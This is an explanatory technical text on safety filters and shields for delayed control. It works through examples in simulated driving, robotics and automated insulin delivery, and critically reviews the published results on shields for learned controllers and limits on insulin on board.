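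*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a robot should consider whether it can stay safe after an action, as well as whether the action itself is safe. The predictive filter is based on the same reasoning. However, the paper's method only chooses among actions that the model suggests, and the paper does not claim a safe set that the robot never leaves or a guarantee for the complete system.

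### The filter's own computing time

The filter also takes time to compute. On the simulated cart in the 2023 study, planning corrections over two, five and ten steps increased the solving time by about 7%, 22% and 60%. If the filter needs $c$ steps to finish, it sends its new command $c$ steps later, so the plan should start with the pending commands and those sent in the meantime. In the position example, one step of computing lowers the last safe position from 0.6 to 0.5 if the robot sends another command of 1 while it waits.

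Singletary and colleagues point out that computing time fits their model well because it can be a whole number of control steps. To ensure this, the computer should always send the command at the end of a fixed period, even if it finishes early. The delay is then slightly longer than necessary on average, but it is constant, so the prediction is for the moment when the command takes effect.

Filters for camera-based robots can be much slower. The one in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes about 220 milliseconds per step when it compares 200 candidate actions to find the safe one closest to the network's. On a robot that needs an action every 20 milliseconds, that would be a delay of 11 steps. Switching directly to a learned safe action is about five times faster and was about as safe on most tasks, but it interferes more with what the robot is doing.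 The filter by Zhang and colleagues replaces the search with a single pass through a network, which saves time but only approximates the smallest correction.

One advantage of a predictive filter is that when a calculation runs late, the computer can send the next command from the previous plan, which is still in memory. That plan already respects the amplitude and rate limits and follows on from the pending commands. On the Crazyflie, which runs at 25 steps per second with ten new commands in each plan, the stored plan lasts about 0.4 seconds. After that the known controller has to take over, so it should be simple enough to run without the optimiser.

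## Simulated driving: shields that remember pending actions

The quadrotor's predictive filter had to search for a new plan 25 times a second. A shield does that work before the system runs, then looks up the permitted actions for the current situation in a table. This is possible when the controller chooses among a few actions, such as accelerate, coast and brake, and the model has a finite number of states. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) builds shields that account for late information and tests them in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), gives the full algorithm and further results.

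### A game against the environment

To compute the table, the engineer treats driving as a safety game between two players who take turns. The controller picks its own car's actions, and the environment picks everyone else's. The controller loses if the game reaches an unsafe state, such as a collision. A winning strategy keeps the car safe whatever other road users do, as long as they make only moves the model allows.

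The algorithm starts with all states except the unsafe ones. It deletes every state in which each available action could lead, after some move by the environment, to an unsafe or deleted state. Each deletion can leave other states without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region, the largest control invariant set that avoids the unsafe states. The maximally permissive strategy allows every action that is certain to keep the game in this region. A shield built from this strategy never changes the actions of a controller that is already safe.

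For example, a car drives towards a wall on a road divided into cells. At each step the controller chooses "brake", "keep speed" or "accelerate", which changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the car then moves as many cells as its new speed. Braking from speed $v$ moves it $v-1$ cells, then $v-2$ and so on, for a total of $v(v-1)/2$. An action that produces the new speed $v'$ first uses $v'$ cells, so the shield permits it if the number of free cells $D$ satisfies

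$$D \ge v' + \frac{v'(v'-1)}{2} = \frac{v'(v'+1)}{2}.$$

At speed 2, braking needs 1 free cell, keeping speed needs 3 and accelerating needs 6. When 2 cells are free, the shield therefore permits only "brake".

### Acting on old observations

Suppose each observation reaches the controller $d$ steps late. At step $n$, the controller has the state from step $n-d$ and the $d$ actions it has taken since, and it must choose an action for the present state, which it has not yet observed. With late actuation, as in the cruise control example, it has the present state, but its new command takes effect only after $d$ pending ones. In both cases, $d$ known actions lie between the last observed state and the state in which the new action takes effect. The two problems are therefore equivalent, and the same table, whose entries are the extended states from the first section, works for both. If sensing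 takes two steps and actuation one, the engineer needs a table for a delay of three steps.

The two kinds of delay still differ in practice. When only the observation is late, the brakes respond at once, so a second, faster sensor can help in an emergency, but it can't speed up a late actuator. A measurement can also carry a time stamp showing its age, whereas the computer has to predict how long a command will take. A controller with late observations has to choose its first $d$ actions before it receives any observation, while a plant with late actuation carries out whatever was already in the queue during those steps. Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested only late observation.

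For the car at speed 2 with one pending action, this table gives the number of free cells at which the shield permits each new action:

| Pending action | New action: brake | New action: keep speed | New action: accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Keep speed | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Accelerate | 6 | 9 | 13 |

If two cells are free and "brake" is pending, the car is safe and may keep its reduced speed for a step. If "keep speed" is pending instead, the car moves two cells and then at least one more, so it hits the wall whatever the controller does next.

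### Building the table one step of delay at a time

*What's to Come is Still Unsure*, the 2018 paper behind the shields' algorithm, presents an incremental method that starts from the game without delay and adds one step of delay at a time. Its journal version, *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure* (Chen, Fränzle and colleagues, 2020), also uses this method. The 2018 paper calls the obvious alternative, solving a single game over all the extended states, impractical for all but trivial delays because the game grows exponentially with the delay.

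For a delay of one step, the algorithm considers every pair of state and pending action. It finds all the states that could follow once the pending action has taken effect and the environment has responded, and it permits a new action only if the table without delay permits that action in all of them. In the wall example, a pending "keep speed" takes the car from two free cells to none, still at speed 2. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but the table without delay permits no action in this state, so the new entry is empty too.

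The controller must never reach an empty entry, so the algorithm removes every permitted action that could lead to one. This can empty more entries, so the algorithm repeats the step until no permitted action can lead to an empty entry. A state is controllable under a given delay if at least one sequence of pending actions leaves a permitted action. A state that is uncontrollable under a short delay is also uncontrollable under a longer one, so the algorithm discards it before building the next table.

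For a delay of two steps, each table entry consists of a state and two pending actions. The algorithm applies the older action, then looks up each possible resulting state, with the newer action still pending, in the table for a one-step delay. It builds the tables for longer delays the same way, up to the longest delay the engineer expects. Finally, it works out which actions are safe to take before the first observation arrives.

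An entry can be empty even when every state the car might be in is safe. Suppose another car is approaching a crossing and may have braked or accelerated since the last observation. If it braked, the shielded car must accelerate to clear the crossing, and if it accelerated, the shielded car must brake. No single action is safe in both cases, so the entry is empty. Keeping a certain distance from danger doesn't always prevent this. Cano Córdoba proves that, for any delay, some games contain uncontrollable states that are arbitrarily many steps from danger.

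The thesis also allows a shield to remember fewer actions than the delay, which makes the table smaller. But the shield must then allow for the worst case for each action it doesn't remember. At speed 2 with one such action, it would need at least 6 free cells, since that action might have been "accelerate". If it remembered that the pending action was "brake", it would need only 1.

### The rate limit as a missing action

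If the controller's output is a target speed, the wall example already contains a rate limit, because the speed can change by at most 1 per step. The game has no action that takes the car from speed 2 to 0, so the calculation never relies on one. At speed 10, the car needs 45 free cells to stop, whereas it would need none without the rate limit.

If the output is an acceleration, the rate limit restricts which action can follow which. Suppose the actuator can't switch directly from "accelerate" to "brake" and has to keep the speed constant for a step in between. At speed 2 with "accelerate" pending, the car moves 3 cells, then another 3 at constant speed, then 2 and 1 as it brakes, so it needs 9 free cells instead of the 6 it would need without the constant-speed step.

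The engineer has to include this restriction before solving the first game, by adding the last action to the state, rather than deleting the forbidden sequences from a finished table. With 7 free cells and "accelerate" pending, the table permits only "brake", so deleting "brake" would leave the car with no permitted action and too little room to stop.

The driving experiments limited acceleration and braking to 2 m/s² but let the car switch from one to the other in a single half-second step. A car with slower brakes would also need a limit on how quickly it can switch.

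### Choosing a replacement action

If the controller proposes an action that isn't in the table entry, the shield must choose a permitted one. Cano Córdoba and colleagues give each state a score. For each permitted action, the shield averages this score over the states the game could then be in, and picks the action with the highest average. The average treats all the environment's moves as equally likely. This assumption affects only the choice among safe actions, so a wrong guess about how other road users behave can reduce the shield's efficiency without making it less safe.

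They tried two scores. Robustness is the smallest number of steps to an unsafe state. Controllability is the longest delay, up to a cutoff, under which the state would still be controllable. The two scores usually lead to the same choice, but they differ in one grid example with a delay of one step, where a robot that has to avoid two forbidden squares may go only up or left. Robustness is higher for up, while average controllability is higher for left, at 2.85 against 2.81.

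A shield can also give the controller a list of permitted actions before the controller chooses, so that the chosen action never needs replacing. The thesis compares all three methods in a game where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. The figures are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps. When the shield provides the list in advance, an intervention means that the list excluded the robot's preferred action.

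| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures: list in advance | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Treasures: replacement by robustness | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Treasures: replacement by controllability | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
| Interventions: list in advance | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |
| Interventions: replacement by robustness | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
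| Interventions: replacement by controllability | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |

The first step of delay reduces the number of treasures collected the most, by 28% for the robot that gets the list of permitted actions in advance. This robot collects more than the others because it can choose the permitted action that best suits its task. The replacement rules move a robot away from danger, so the shield intervenes less often afterwards.

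Controllability causes fewer interventions than robustness at short delays but loses this advantage at three steps, probably because the cutoff was also three steps. At that delay, the shield lets the robot enter only states that are controllable under three steps of delay, so they all have the maximum score and the rule can't be used to choose between them.

### An intersection and a crosswalk

In the first driving experiment, two cars approached an intersection without traffic lights. The shielded car used CARLA's default driver, modified to drive more recklessly. This driver isn't a learned controller, but the shield would treat one the same way.

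The game recorded each car's distance from the crossing in steps of 2 metres, up to 100 metres, and its speed in steps of 1 m/s, up to 20 m/s. By design, the model overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking.

The experiments used delays of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds. Without delay, the shield braked continuously until the car was out of danger. With longer delays, it started braking earlier and intervened for longer in total, but it also switched on and off several times in a single approach. It switched repeatedly because it braked for the worst the other car could have done since the last observation, then stopped when a new observation showed that this hadn't happened.

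Cano Córdoba and colleagues report that the shields prevented collisions in all the scenarios they tried, with various starting positions and speeds. They don't give the number of runs or interventions. They also don't report what happened with a shield that ignored the delay, so the experiment can't show how many collisions the longer memory prevented.

In the second experiment, the car approached a crosswalk. The model let a pedestrian move up to 1 metre in any direction every half second, so after a delay of 1.5 seconds the pedestrian could be 3 metres from the last observed position. The shield braked earlier as the delay grew. A state counted as unsafe if the car exceeded 2 m/s within 5 metres of a pedestrian who was closer to the crosswalk than the car was. The speed condition makes sense because no shield can guarantee that a pedestrian won't walk into a stationary car.

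The car never broke this rule. But the game occasionally entered a state with no permitted action, which shouldn't happen if the model is correct. The researchers attribute this to rounding.

### Table size and rounding

Computing the shields took under three minutes on a desktop computer, even for the longest delay:

| Delay | Intersection | Crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 0.5 s | 13 s | 9 s |
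| 1.0 s | 48 s | 34 s |
| 1.5 s | 167 s | 119 s |

The intersection game has 51 possible distances and 21 possible speeds for each car, or about 1.1 million combinations. With three actions, each step of delay can triple the number of table entries, to about 31 million at a delay of 1.5 seconds. The computing time grew slightly faster, by a factor of about 3.5 for each of the last two steps.

These tables are manageable because the model is coarse. At 1 m/s, a car travels half a metre per step, which is a quarter of a cell. If the model always rounds this down, the car never moves, and if it always rounds up, the car moves four times too fast. The game also checks for collisions only every half second, and the published rule counts a collision only when both cars are the same distance from the crossing. Suppose one car is 4 metres away at 12 m/s and the other is 2 metres away at 4 m/s. At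 the next check, the first car is 2 metres past the crossing and the second has just reached it. The distances don't match at either check, although the cars come close enough to collide in between.

A finer model needs a much larger table. If the engineer halves the time step, a 1.5-second delay contains six pending actions instead of three, giving 729 possible sequences instead of 27. Halving the steps in distance and speed for both cars multiplies the number of states by 16. Together, these changes increase the table from 31 million entries to about 13 billion.

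*You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) extends games with delay to timed games, in which the exact timing of events matters. *Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023) shows how to translate games with delay into another well-studied kind of game, so that known results about complexity and the longest delay worth considering carry over.

### When the model or the delay is wrong

The guarantee covers only the behaviour included in the model. If the other driver can brake harder or the pedestrian can run faster than the game allows, the car may enter a state that the algorithm considered unreachable. The shield's behaviour there is undefined, as Cano Córdoba acknowledges, so a practical version needs a fallback such as full braking. Full braking is reasonable in front of a wall, but it could stop a car in the middle of an intersection.

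The shield must also assume a delay at least as long as the actual one. Suppose the car is at speed 2 with four free cells before a wall, and the shield assumes a delay of one step. It remembers a pending "brake" and permits "accelerate". But if the actual delay is two steps and an older "keep speed" is also pending, the car moves 2 cells, then 1, and hits the wall during the next move of 2.

If a measurement arrives early but the shield processes it as if it had the full assumed delay, the shield will count some actions twice, as the cruise control predictor did when its delay was set too long. The simplest solution is to hold every measurement until it reaches the assumed age. The shield then works with a constant delay, while the controller can still use the newer information to drive better.

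Longer assumed delays and more pessimistic models make the shield safer but more intrusive. Probabilistic shields are less intrusive because they block an action only when its estimated risk is too high. But *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that the standard versions don't limit the total risk, because they judge each decision separately. If a shield accepts a 1% risk at each of 100 decisions, the total risk can reach 63%. The paper proposes shields that limit the total risk.

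A shield can also update its model with new data while the system runs. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this, but the controller may have to try actions outside the shield's current list to collect useful data. Other shields replace the table with a learned forecast, as in the insulin study in the next section.

### A shield for computing delay

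*Shield-Based Safe Control with Compensation of Computation Delays of Nonlinear Discrete-Time Systems* (Ushio, 2024) uses a shield without a table for a controller that needs several steps to compute each command. As in the cruise control example, a predictor calculates the state in which the new command will take effect, and the shield checks the command against a barrier condition at that state. Before the system starts, the engineer fills the queue with commands that pass the same check.

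The predictor also simplifies the barrier. If a command normally takes two steps to affect the barrier, a computing delay of three steps raises this to five. A high-order barrier that treats the pending commands as part of the state would then need five nested conditions, each of which the designer would have to tune, while a barrier that uses the predicted state needs only two.

Ushio simulated a robot that moves at constant speed and has to go around a disc with a radius of 1. The computing delay was one step. With the predictor, the robot followed the edge of the disc and then continued past it. Without the predictor, the simulation stopped because no command passed the check. By then the robot was inside the disc, about 0.81 from its centre.

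The computation grows only in proportion to the delay, since the predictor runs the model once for each pending command. But the method assumes an exact model, doesn't consider an opponent, and sets no limits on the command. In the simulation, the controller's formula initially gives a turn rate of 12.5 radians per second, or about two full rotations per second. The proof holds only while a permitted command exists, whereas the game algorithm establishes in advance that one exists in every situation the shield allows.

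The two methods could be combined for the intersection. If the model predicts the shielded car's motion exactly, the computer can calculate that car's position and speed from the last observation and the actions since. Only the other car's state remains uncertain, and in this game its possible moves don't depend on what the shielded car does. The table could list the shielded car's predicted state with the other car's last observed state, and leave out the pending actions. It would have about 1.1 million entries regardless of the delay.

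## Insulin dosing: limiting doses that have not yet acted

A driving shield can list its pending actions because there are only a few of them. An insulin pump may deliver a dose every five minutes, and each dose acts for hours. If the effect lasts four hours, 48 doses are pending at any moment, and even three dose sizes allow about $8\times10^{22}$ possible sequences. Insulin controllers therefore usually add up the remaining effect of the pending doses and limit the total.

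People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. An automated insulin delivery system measures their glucose with a sensor under the skin, calculates a dose and delivers it through a pump. Basal insulin is the steady background supply, and a bolus is a larger single dose for a meal or a high reading. The usual target is a glucose level between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). High levels damage blood vessels over years, while very low ones can cause a coma within hours.

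An insulin pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered; it can only stop adding more. *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Taku, Gupta and Singhal, 2026) puts the peak action of rapid-acting insulin at 90 to 120 minutes after the dose, so by the time the sensor detects low glucose, the dose that caused it may be two hours old.

### How reasonable corrections add up to an overdose

Suppose a person's glucose is 200 mg/dL, the target is 110, and each unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 50. The right correction is $90/50 = 1.8$ units. Suppose also that half of a dose's effect is still to come after an hour, a quarter after two hours and so on, and that nothing else changes the glucose level. A controller that looks only at the latest reading recalculates the correction every 30 minutes:

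| Time | Glucose | New dose | Insulin still to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 200 mg/dL | 1.8 units | 1.8 units |
| 30 min | 174 mg/dL | 1.3 units | 2.5 units |
| 60 min | 136 mg/dL | 0.5 units | 2.3 units |
| 90 min | 102 mg/dL | 0 | 1.6 units |

The controller has delivered 3.6 units, twice the right amount. After 90 minutes the reading is normal, but the remaining insulin will lower glucose by another 82 mg/dL, to 20. In reality the liver would release some glucose and the person would probably feel unwell and eat, but a controller can't depend on either.

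Doctors and engineers call this insulin stacking. A cap of 2 units per dose would have allowed every dose in the table. A monitor that suspends the pump at 70 mg/dL wouldn't have helped either, because the last dose came half an hour before the reading of 102, which was still above that threshold. Like the F-15's first monitor, it would have measured the effects of commands too late to stop them.

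### Insulin on board and the largest next dose

Insulin on board is the estimated amount of insulin that the pump has delivered but that has not yet acted. If $u_j$ is the dose at time $t_j$, and $w$ is the share of a dose that remains after a given time, the amount on board at time $t$ is

$$I(t)=\sum_{j} u_j\,w(t-t_j).$$

The share $w$ starts at 1 and falls to zero. In the example it halves every 60 minutes, so over 30 minutes it falls by a factor of $q = 2^{-1/2} \approx 0.707$. If the pump delivers 1 unit every 30 minutes, the amount on board just after a dose approaches

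$$1+q+q^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-q}\approx 3.4\ \text{units}.$$

The insulin that has not yet acted reaches 2.6 units after four doses and 3.2 after eight. Every dose is the same size and within a cap of 1 unit, so the doses would satisfy both an amplitude limit and a rate limit. Yet 3.4 units would lower this person's glucose by 171 mg/dL.

A hard limit $\bar I$ on the total prevents this. If $I^-$ is the amount on board just before the next dose, the new total is $I^- + u$, so the dose has to satisfy

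$$0\le u\le \min\big(u_{\max},\ \bar I-I^-\big).$$

With a limit of 2 units, if the controller always outputs 1 unit, the pump delivers 1, 1 and 0.79 units, and then 0.59 units every time. In the long run the pump can only replace the insulin that has been used up, which is $(1-q)\bar I$ per dose, or about 1.2 units per hour. The limit still allows a single large dose when little insulin is on board, which a cap on each dose low enough to prevent stacking would not.

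This limit is unusually easy to enforce. The amount of insulin on board never rises between doses, so checking it at each dose is enough, and a dose of zero always passes. The braking car's filter, by contrast, could run out of valid commands.

A rate limit can remove this option. Suppose the dose may fall by at most 0.2 units from one dose to the next. After two doses of 1 unit, 1.21 units are left when the next dose is due. The rate limit requires that dose to be at least 0.8 units, which brings the total to 2.01. Since a pump can stop at once, a designer should apply the rate limit only to increases.

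The other difficulty arises when the limit tightens. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, by Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues, limits insulin on board to 6 units during the day and 3 units from 22:00. If 6 units are on board at 21:59, even a dose of zero cannot satisfy the limit a minute later. With the decay above, reaching 3 units would take an hour without insulin. A hard version of the limit would therefore have to start tightening at 21:00 and reach 4.2 units by 21:30.

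The limit applies to an estimate of the insulin on board. The pump records exactly what it delivered, but the curve $w$ describes a typical body. If this person's insulin halves every 90 minutes instead of 60, the steady dose of 0.59 units builds up to 2.8 units on board while the software still shows 2.

The estimate also depends on a correct record of past doses. If a 1-unit dose is missing from the record, the next permitted dose can be up to 1 unit too large. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) examined a rewritten dosing algorithm for Trio, an open-source system. It found that small bugs can accumulate until the software crosses a threshold in its rules and delivers a clearly different dose. After corrections, the new version matched the old one in simulation.

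### How delivery systems use the limit

The right limit depends on how much insulin the person needs at that moment. *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* calculates it from the glucose level $G$:

$$I_{\text{req}}=\frac{G-G_{\text{ref}}}{CF},$$

where $G_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference level and $CF$ is the drop in glucose per unit. If the required amount exceeds the amount on board, the pump may deliver the difference on top of the basal dose. Otherwise it may deliver at most the basal dose. The controller's earlier doses count as insulin on board only as far as they differ from the basal supply, so the ordinary background insulin doesn't use up the allowance.

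In the stacking example, after 30 minutes the person needs 1.27 units and has 1.27 units on board. The rule therefore allows no further correction, and glucose settles at 110.

Meals need a different limit because food also raises glucose after a delay. A person about to eat needs insulin before glucose rises, when the formula above would allow little or none. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) sets limits in real time, with separate strategies for fasting and for the hours after a meal. It extends an earlier method that assumed a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate.

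Systems enforce the limit in different ways. *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control* compares the estimated insulin on board with its limit and multiplies the controller's dose by a factor between 0 and 1. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* combines a learned bolus with a safety layer that changes the glucose target when the estimated insulin on board gets too close to the limit or exceeds it. The ordinary controller then suspends its infusion, which reduces later insulin but can't remove a bolus already under the skin. The dose formula above must therefore also limit a learned bolus before delivery.

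A fixed limit becomes less suitable when the person's response to insulin changes, for example with exercise or illness. If a unit lowers glucose by 70 mg/dL instead of 50, a limit of 2 units allows a drop of 140 mg/dL instead of 100. Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues argue that because this response changes constantly, the limit has to adapt to the person's current situation (*Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*, 2022).

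### A learned agent that adjusts the limit

In *Long-Term Adaptation of Closed-Loop Glucose Regulation Via Reinforcement Learning Tools*, Serafini, Rosales and Garelli use a learned agent to make that adjustment. An existing controller called ARG (Automatic Regulation of Glucose) calculates the insulin dose, and a safety layer reduces it to keep insulin on board within the limit. Once a week, the agent raises or lowers the limit by up to 10%. Its only inputs are the fractions of the past week that the person's glucose was below 70 mg/dL and above 180 mg/dL.

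The agent learned by trial and error on ten virtual adults whose sensitivity to insulin varied. It lost 2 points if glucose was low more than 2.5% of the time, lost 1 point if glucose was instead high more than 20% of the time, and otherwise gained 10. To save computation, the simulation represented each week by a single meal and the hours after it.

In the test, sensitivity changed by up to 20% from week to week for 16 weeks. Serafini and colleagues compared the agent with a simple rule that lowered the limit by 5% after too many lows and raised it by 5% after too many highs. They judged the agent better for nine of the ten adults. In eight of them it eliminated low glucose, but in adult 7 it increased the time below 70 mg/dL from 1.5% to 9.3%.

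Averaged over the ten virtual adults, the same ten the agent had trained on, time with glucose below 70 mg/dL fell only from 1.9% to 1.5%, while time above 180 mg/dL rose from 9.3% to 14.4%. In one simulated week, adult 3 spent 77% of the time above 180. The agent therefore mostly reduced low glucose at the expense of more high glucose, a tradeoff its reward encouraged.

The arrangement keeps the learned part away from individual doses, so a bad decision takes effect slowly and a doctor could review it. But the learned agent can move the limit, so the limit is hard only if its movement is bounded. Sixteen consecutive increases of 10% would multiply it by 4.6, and the published training settings list no maximum. A fixed upper bound on the multiplier would solve this without affecting ordinary adjustments.

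### Eight safe algorithms and unseen patients

Networks that choose the doses themselves need more safeguards. Kwon and colleagues tested such networks on 30 simulated people: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Every five minutes a network can recommend a bolus and a meal, while the simulator delivers the basal insulin. The simulator rejects a bolus if glucose is below 70 mg/dL, if the last bolus was less than an hour ago, or if the person has already had eight boluses that day.

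The networks came from eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms that limit expected violations during training. Each network trained on one patient and then treated nine others of the same age group and diabetes type for seven simulated days.

Seven of the eight algorithms lost 8 to 13 percentage points of time in range, the share of time that blood glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Time in range fell from 87.3% to 76.7% for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and from 85.3% to 75.2% for PPO-Lag, a widely used method with an adjustable penalty for constraint violations. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept even the patient it was trained on in range only 37% of the time, so the problem was its training.

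The networks receive the insulin on board as an input, but they can't observe how strongly a new patient responds to it, so a dose that was right for the training patient can be too large for the new one. Kwon and colleagues trained on a single patient because real data on individual patients are scarce, and this probably exaggerates the loss.

### A shield that forecasts glucose

The proposed remedy is a shield that uses another neural network to forecast the effect of each candidate dose. The driving shields instead used a table computed from a formal model.

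The forecasting network first summarises the recent history of glucose, insulin on board, carbohydrates and meal times. It then runs several learned equations forward in time, each of which produces a possible curve of glucose changes. To adapt the forecast to a patient, it finds the mixture of curves that best fits that patient's recent data. If the columns of $G$ are the curves and $y$ is what actually happened, the weights are

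$$w^*=\arg\min_w \|Gw-y\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2,$$

where the last term keeps the weights from becoming too large. This takes one small calculation and no retraining. The forecast is the current glucose level plus the weighted sum of the changes.

For each decision, the shield takes the few bolus sizes to which the network assigns the highest probabilities and pairs each with every meal size. It flags a combination if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or exceeds an upper threshold somewhat below 180. The lower threshold is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70 to allow for forecast errors. Below 60 mg/dL, the shield stops forecasting and recommends a fixed amount of carbohydrate, typically 15 grams, and no insulin.

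The shield improved time in range for most algorithms, but by very different amounts:

| Patients | Average change over eight algorithms | PPO-Lag | CPO | Smallest gain or largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +4.5 points | +8.1 | +4.7 | −0.2 |
| Type 2 with pump | +7.8 points | +14.2 | +13.5 | +2.0 |
| Type 2 without pump | +4.4 points | +4.5 | +5.2 | +0.7 |

The 13 to 14% gains that the paper highlights are therefore percentage-point gains in time in range, for two strong algorithms in one group, people with type 2 diabetes who use a pump. In that group, CPO reached 95% time in range and PPO-Lag reached 93%. In people with type 2 diabetes who don't use a pump, the shield made glucose more variable for three algorithms, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to the sudden rise in glucose after rescue carbohydrates.

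The shield can only choose among the actions the network proposes, so it did little for PCPO. It also makes the computation 33 to 41 times slower. This is acceptable here because there are five minutes for each decision, but it would be too slow for a drone.

In another test, the shield still added about 2 to 5 points when the simulated patients followed only half of the recommendations. These figures are slightly optimistic because Kwon and colleagues report the best of four penalty settings for each algorithm.

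### Where the shield lets a dangerous dose through

A hard limit would give a flagged dose a probability of zero. This shield instead subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from its score before the scores become probabilities, which multiplies its relative probability by $e^{-5}$, $e^{-10}$ or $e^{-15}$. What remains depends on how strongly the network prefers the dose. If the shield flags just that dose, the probabilities are:

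| Probability before the shield | Penalty 5 | Penalty 10 | Penalty 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.00003% |
| 90% | 5.7% | 0.04% | 0.0003% |
| 99.9% | 87% | 4.3% | 0.03% |

A network's high probability for a dose can therefore outweigh the weakest penalty, and a network can be confident but wrong about an unfamiliar patient. If the shield flags every option, the penalties cancel out and the probabilities don't change. If it flags every option it checked, larger or smaller doses it didn't check become more likely. A separate rule discourages large boluses when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, but this is also only a penalty.

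Kwon and colleagues say they use finite penalties to discourage risky actions while leaving some probability for the alternatives. They chose the penalty for each algorithm based on its performance on separate validation data. Finite penalties prevent a wrong forecast from ruling out every action, but always permitting "no bolus" would be a simpler way to do this.

The shield also skips the forecast check when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues explain that near the boundary, small amounts of noise made the shield overreact and repeatedly recommend carbohydrates, so they rely on the network's smoother behaviour in that range. This overreaction is likely because the forecast starts at the present moment. At a glucose level of 75, every option is already below the threshold of 80, so the shield flags them all.

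The simulator already rejects insulin when glucose is below 70, but between 70 and 80 a bolus can go through without any forecast, even though the margin to a low is smallest there. Banning boluses in that range would close this gap without recommending any carbohydrates.

The protection below 60 mg/dL is also less strict than it sounds. The main text says the shield blocks all insulin, but the software description says the shield only penalises giving it. The difference did not affect these experiments because the simulator's own rule prevented such doses with or without the shield.

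The forecast also has to be accurate enough. Kwon and colleagues prove that if, with probability $1-\alpha$, the forecast is never more than 10 mg/dL too high during the forecast period, a dose that passes keeps glucose at 70 mg/dL or above with at least that probability. This is because the forecast for a passing dose never falls below 80, so the real level can't fall below 70 if the forecast is at most 10 too high.

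The margin of 10 mg/dL was set at about twice the forecast's typical error, which was 4.4 mg/dL over two hours. But errors were much larger in a second test, on unseen patients. After the forecasts were adapted to each patient, the average error was about 8 to 9 mg/dL for adolescents and adults with type 2 diabetes, 13 for adults with type 1, and 30 for children with type 1, which is three times the margin. The adaptation reduced errors by only 1 to 10%.

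Even an accurate forecast can let dangerous doses pass. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1%, so the forecast may be badly wrong for 10 of 1,000 proposed doses, and that 20 of the 1,000 are dangerous. All 10 errors could fall among the dangerous doses, in which case half of the dangerous doses could pass. The guarantee also covers only the period of the forecast, and with the decay from the earlier example, a quarter of a dose has yet to act after two hours.

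### Blocking the dose outright

The same benchmark includes a shield with hard rules, modelled on commercial pumps that suspend insulin when glucose is low. When glucose is below 70 mg/dL, the shield blocks every bolus and forces the person to eat. It also blocks boluses when glucose is below 100 and falling. Above 250, it forces a correction if less than 2 units of insulin are on board.

These are the rates of low and high glucose events that Kwon and colleagues report for type 1 diabetes:

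| Algorithm | Lows: no shield | Lows: forecast | Lows: hard rules | Highs: no shield | Highs: forecast | Highs: hard rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 12.4% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 7.1% |
| PPO-Lag | 13.3% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 14.2% |
| CRPO | 13.1% | 10.3% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 12.7% |

The hard rules prevented more lows with every algorithm but caused many more highs. Kwon and colleagues conclude that fixed rules reduce one danger but increase another. That is true of these rules, but it doesn't show that hard blocking causes the tradeoff. The rule-based shield also forces meals and corrections, which can push glucose back and forth, and it makes no forecasts. The comparison lacks a shield that uses the forecasts and gives flagged doses a probability of zero.

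*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) comes closer to this with a controller called TSODE. A learned policy proposes a bolus, and a neural network forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes. If the forecast fails a safety test, the controller searches for the largest reduced dose that passes. If it finds none, it gives no bolus. It then applies fixed limits to the result, including a cap on insulin on board and a separate cap late at night.

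The safety test uses a weighted average of the forecast glucose levels and the speed at which they fall. TSODE sets the margin large enough to cover a chosen share of the errors in earlier forecasts. This method, called conformal calibration, works as long as new errors resemble the old ones, which may not hold for a new patient.

TSODE's forecast test covers only 30 minutes, but insulin takes 90 to 120 minutes to reach its peak. TSODE also skips the test when glucose is high and rising, which is when a controller is most likely to stack doses. In both cases, the protection comes from the cap on insulin on board, which is much simpler to calculate.

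In simulation, TSODE kept virtual adults in range 83.75% of the time, according to the results table and the conclusion, although the abstract gives 87.9%. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 8.8% of the time, compared with 22% and 23% for two conventional controllers. That is still more than two hours a day, and Serafini and colleagues give 4% as the accepted maximum. The simulated meals were also the same size at the same times every day.

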